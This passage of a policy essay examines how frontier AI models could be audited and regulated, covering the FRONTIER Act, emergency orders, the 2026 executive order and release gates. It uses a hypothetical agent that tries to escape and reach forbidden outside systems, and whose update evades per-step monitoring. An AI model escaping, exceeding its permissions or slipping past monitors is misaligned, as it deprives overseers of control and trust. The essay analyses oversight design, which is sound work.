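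An auditor could instead review only what has changed since the previous audit. This would save a lot of work on routine updates, but somebody has to decide which updates need a review. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is partly circular, because a developer must know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. Because the definition concerns deployment, it also may not cover extra training that alters a model's behaviour but not its features, unless officials treat the result as a new model. The criteria the Under Secretary must write could settle this.

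Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a report on the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it deploys the change. The report must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in the assessments. The Under Secretary could order a new audit, but the change would not automatically require one.

Small changes can also add up. If Larkfield's monitoring catches 98% of escapes and each of 12 updates lowers that share by one percentage point, the share will fall to 86%, even though no single update might look significant. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version an auditor examined, which may be several releases old.

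Embedded evaluators avoid much of the delay at the start of an audit because they already have permissions and know whom to ask. They can also watch training as it happens, and Ball suggests that AI tools could help with continuous audits. But evaluators who spend a year among a developer's staff may start to share the staff's assumptions. Continuous monitoring also doesn't produce a dated opinion for an insurer to rely on. An accrediting authority might therefore require embedded teams to rotate their members and issue dated opinions at fixed intervals.

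Auditors can do some of their work before a large training run, or before a developer's own staff start using a new model. Much of the evidence would then be ready by release day, and the auditor might catch a danger to the company's own systems in time. Before training, there is no model to test, so the auditor can examine the plan, the security and the monitoring but has to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would normally require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer that finished a model every 28 days could put about three into internal use between summaries.

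In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few customers, and an auditor examines the evidence before the model goes to more. Ball argues that developers can learn how to improve their safeguards only from large-scale use by real people. Early customers may be more careful than the public, though, and a small group may never encounter a rare failure. Staging also stops working once a developer lets anyone download a model's weights.

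An audit opinion could also expire when its assumptions stop being true. Osterby might write that its opinion on Larkfield's monitoring holds only while the agent has the same tools, three people answer alarms each night, and the monitoring catches at least 95% of staged escapes each month. If the monitoring caught 91% in May, the opinion would lapse and Larkfield could no longer show it to insurers. The seven-day supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act work similarly, but the bill does not expressly require a developer to tell its IVO about each change. Automatic expiry could also leave customers without a valid opinion overnight, much as a security patch can leave a government agency without certified encryption.

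### One update under three designs

Suppose Larkfield has repaired the supplier's test environments, and Osterby finishes a new audit on 1 February. The monitoring now catches 98% of staged escapes. On 3 March Larkfield finishes training an update that makes its agent faster at long jobs. The agent has the same tools and features, but it has learned to divide its work into many small steps. Larkfield's monitoring checks each step separately, so it catches only 80% of staged escapes, and nobody has noticed the drop.

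**With a yearly audit**, Larkfield releases the update on 3 March and Osterby returns 335 days later. The February audit could still help if Osterby had recommended that Larkfield's own staff repeat the staged escapes before every release. For those 11 months, customers would depend on Larkfield to follow this advice, and no outsider would check that it did.

**With a review after each substantial modification**, a Larkfield manager has to decide whether the update is substantial. The agent has no new features, so she can honestly decide that it needs no review. Basing the trigger on a test result would work better. Suppose Larkfield must stage 100 escapes before every release and call Osterby if the monitoring catches fewer than 93. It would catch about 80, so Osterby would come back. Osterby could spend two weeks on the monitoring without interviewing the night staff again, and Larkfield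 could release a repaired version in late March. Osterby would need to change the 100 escapes regularly, or Larkfield's engineers might adjust the monitoring to catch those and little else.

**With a staged release**, Larkfield uses the update in 1% of sessions for two weeks, or 1,400 sessions at 10,000 a day. If the agent tries to reach a forbidden outside system once in every 5,000 sessions, the chance that it will try at least once in that time is about 24%. On this evidence alone, Osterby would probably approve the next stage. Two more weeks at 10% would raise the chance of at least one attempt to about 95%, but these would be real attempts, and the monitoring would miss about a fifth of them. Staging would limit the damage from this fault but might not reveal it early.

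### From a verifier's warning to an emergency order

Osterby could find the fault and still have no power to stop the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a licensed IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk could only refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order, and the bill sets no deadline for this decision. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, even one too small to need an IVO.

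An order could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. It could be narrow, for example by banning an agent from customers' servers but letting researchers continue to study it. The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
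2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding of the facts. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding each time.

Suppose Osterby makes its finding on 1 May and refers it by 4 May, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on 6 May. Larkfield requests a hearing on the last possible day, 16 May. The Secretary must decide by 15 June and has until 20 June to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order issued on 18 June would run until 16 September.

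By then, Larkfield would have finished four more models, at one release every 28 days. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to any model Larkfield made by modifying the banned one, and to any later model it trained largely on the banned model's outputs. Larkfield could not avoid the order by giving the same agent a new version number.

A developer that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might afford the penalty for a while. But anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more.

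Larkfield would have limited protection against a mistaken order. An officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified.

The bill does much less about serious weaknesses that are not yet urgent. If Osterby reported that Larkfield's monitoring was inadequate but saw no imminent danger, Larkfield would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The daily penalties would apply if Larkfield failed to send this description, but it is not clear that they would apply if it failed to make the repair. Regulations could make some repairs compulsory. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before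 a catastrophe is imminent.

When the Secretary could suspend a model would depend largely on how they interpreted "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model posing such a chance today already qualifies, even if no disaster is close. This reading would let the government suspend a model earlier, but also on weaker evidence.

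### Audits and promises without power to halt

Most audits only inform people who may then act. After a critical report, an insurer might raise its price or a hospital might cancel its contract. METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but it cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits could have a stronger effect. Large developers would have a legal duty to comply with their own safety frameworks, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it. If Larkfield's framework prohibited the release of any agent whose monitoring caught fewer than 95% of escapes, Osterby's finding of 80% could support an injunction. If the framework required only "strong monitoring", the case would be much weaker. This could encourage developers to write vague frameworks, unless the government's minimum requirements prevented it.

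Under the White House Accord, a company's board committee could hold back a model after a bad audit, but no outsider could make it do so. Regulators can still use existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether leading AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. An audit that contradicted a company's public safety claims could be useful evidence in such a case, though the case would probably last much longer than the model stayed on sale.

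### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government has already delayed frontier models without a law that creates a release gate. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

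The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select. The public might get a model later still. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

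On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This removed public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. This resembled a staged release, except that officials decided when the model could move to the next stage.

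*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that one president controls releases in near-total secrecy and could favour political allies. For example, he could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

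Ball reached the same conclusion in June from a position friendlier to the administration. He thought its safety concerns were legitimate but complained that nobody, including the officials themselves, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. He also predicted that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared GPT-5.6 about a month before they completed the voluntary framework. His complaint about clarity has held up better. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

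The administration's answer is in the order itself, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer describes the order accurately but doesn't answer the critics' main point, because the Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic. After that, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. "Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. It is harder to say whether the term still applies, because the framework is secret and the White House has since promoted self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that with the September accord the administration "apparently went in the other direction".

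The FRONTIER Act would restrict this kind of informal control. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes emergency orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, a restriction for that reason would have required a stated basis and an opportunity for a hearing. But a government could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as the danger of foreign spies copying the model.

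### Private audits and government tests

Accredited auditors are unlikely to replace government testing for national security risks. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ball would give private auditors most of the regulatory work, but he would still have security agencies test for the threats they know best, such as foreign hackers who target developers.

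Government tests cannot replace audits either. The tests in the June order cover advanced cyber capabilities, so they would not show whether Larkfield had followed its safety framework or whether anyone answered its alarms at night.

Audits could be most useful to the government as a source of evidence. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If Osterby reported that a new agent was unusually good at avoiding detection, officials could focus their own tests on that. They could also warn Osterby about a new attack technique if some of its staff had security clearances, which an accrediting authority could arrange for a few people at each auditor.

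Osterby and the NSA might run some of the same tests, such as whether an agent can break into a power company. Two 30-day tests would take 60 days one after the other, but only 30 if run at the same time. The second test could also catch mistakes in the first, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Finding mistakes would be harder if the NSA kept its methods secret, because Osterby could not work out why their results differed.

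A shortage of government experts could change this division of labour. Ball wrote in June that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. Officials who could not run their own tests might adopt an auditor's conclusion, and the private audit would replace the government's judgement without anyone having planned it.

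### The case for and against a mandatory release gate

On 10 November 2026, Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require the NSA to review powerful models before their first release and again before deployment after a substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

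The best argument for a gate is that some releases are irreversible. An emergency order can make Larkfield switch off an agent on its own servers, but it cannot recover weights that 100,000 people have downloaded. A gate also changes who bears the risk of uncertainty, because it keeps a model off sale until somebody has looked at it, while emergency orders leave it on sale until officials have enough evidence to act. Rivals would have to wait too, so a careful developer would lose fewer customers.

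The events of June also support a gate with published rules. If the government is going to delay some models anyway, developers would be better off with a deadline, a known standard and a right to go to court. Both Ball and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace informal control with clear law, though neither proposes requiring advance approval for every model.

The strongest argument against a gate is that nobody can yet say what a model must do to pass. Without a standard, officials could keep refusing models out of caution or approve almost anything under pressure. The Gottheimer bill's deadline protects developers from endless delay, but if the NSA could not keep up with reviews, some models would pass unexamined when time ran out, possibly including dangerous ones. If four developers each released a model every 28 days and every release needed a review, the NSA would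 have to complete about 52 reviews a year. It would have about four under way at any time, or nearly nine if it extended them all to 60 days.

Delay also costs more in AI than in slower industries. Ball points out that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period were four months, a 60-day review could take up half of it, unless rivals had to wait as well. A review just before release would come too late to prevent harm that a model does while only its developer is using it. And a president who wanted to punish a company could do so more easily if its products needed official approval.

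Given these objections, requiring official approval for every update looks like a mistake. A narrower requirement is easier to defend. It could cover the release of a powerful model's weights, which nobody can undo, and the first use, even inside the company, of a model much more capable than its predecessors. Such cases would be far fewer, so officials could examine each one properly. An accredited auditor could prepare the evidence during training, and a court could review a refusal. Routine updates could go ahead after a measured test like Larkfield's 100 staged escapes.

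Even a narrow gate would be difficult to enact. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought it could join a larger package in time for a December vote. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks. But Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Neither reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a gate would need either Trump's signature or substantial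 Republican support.
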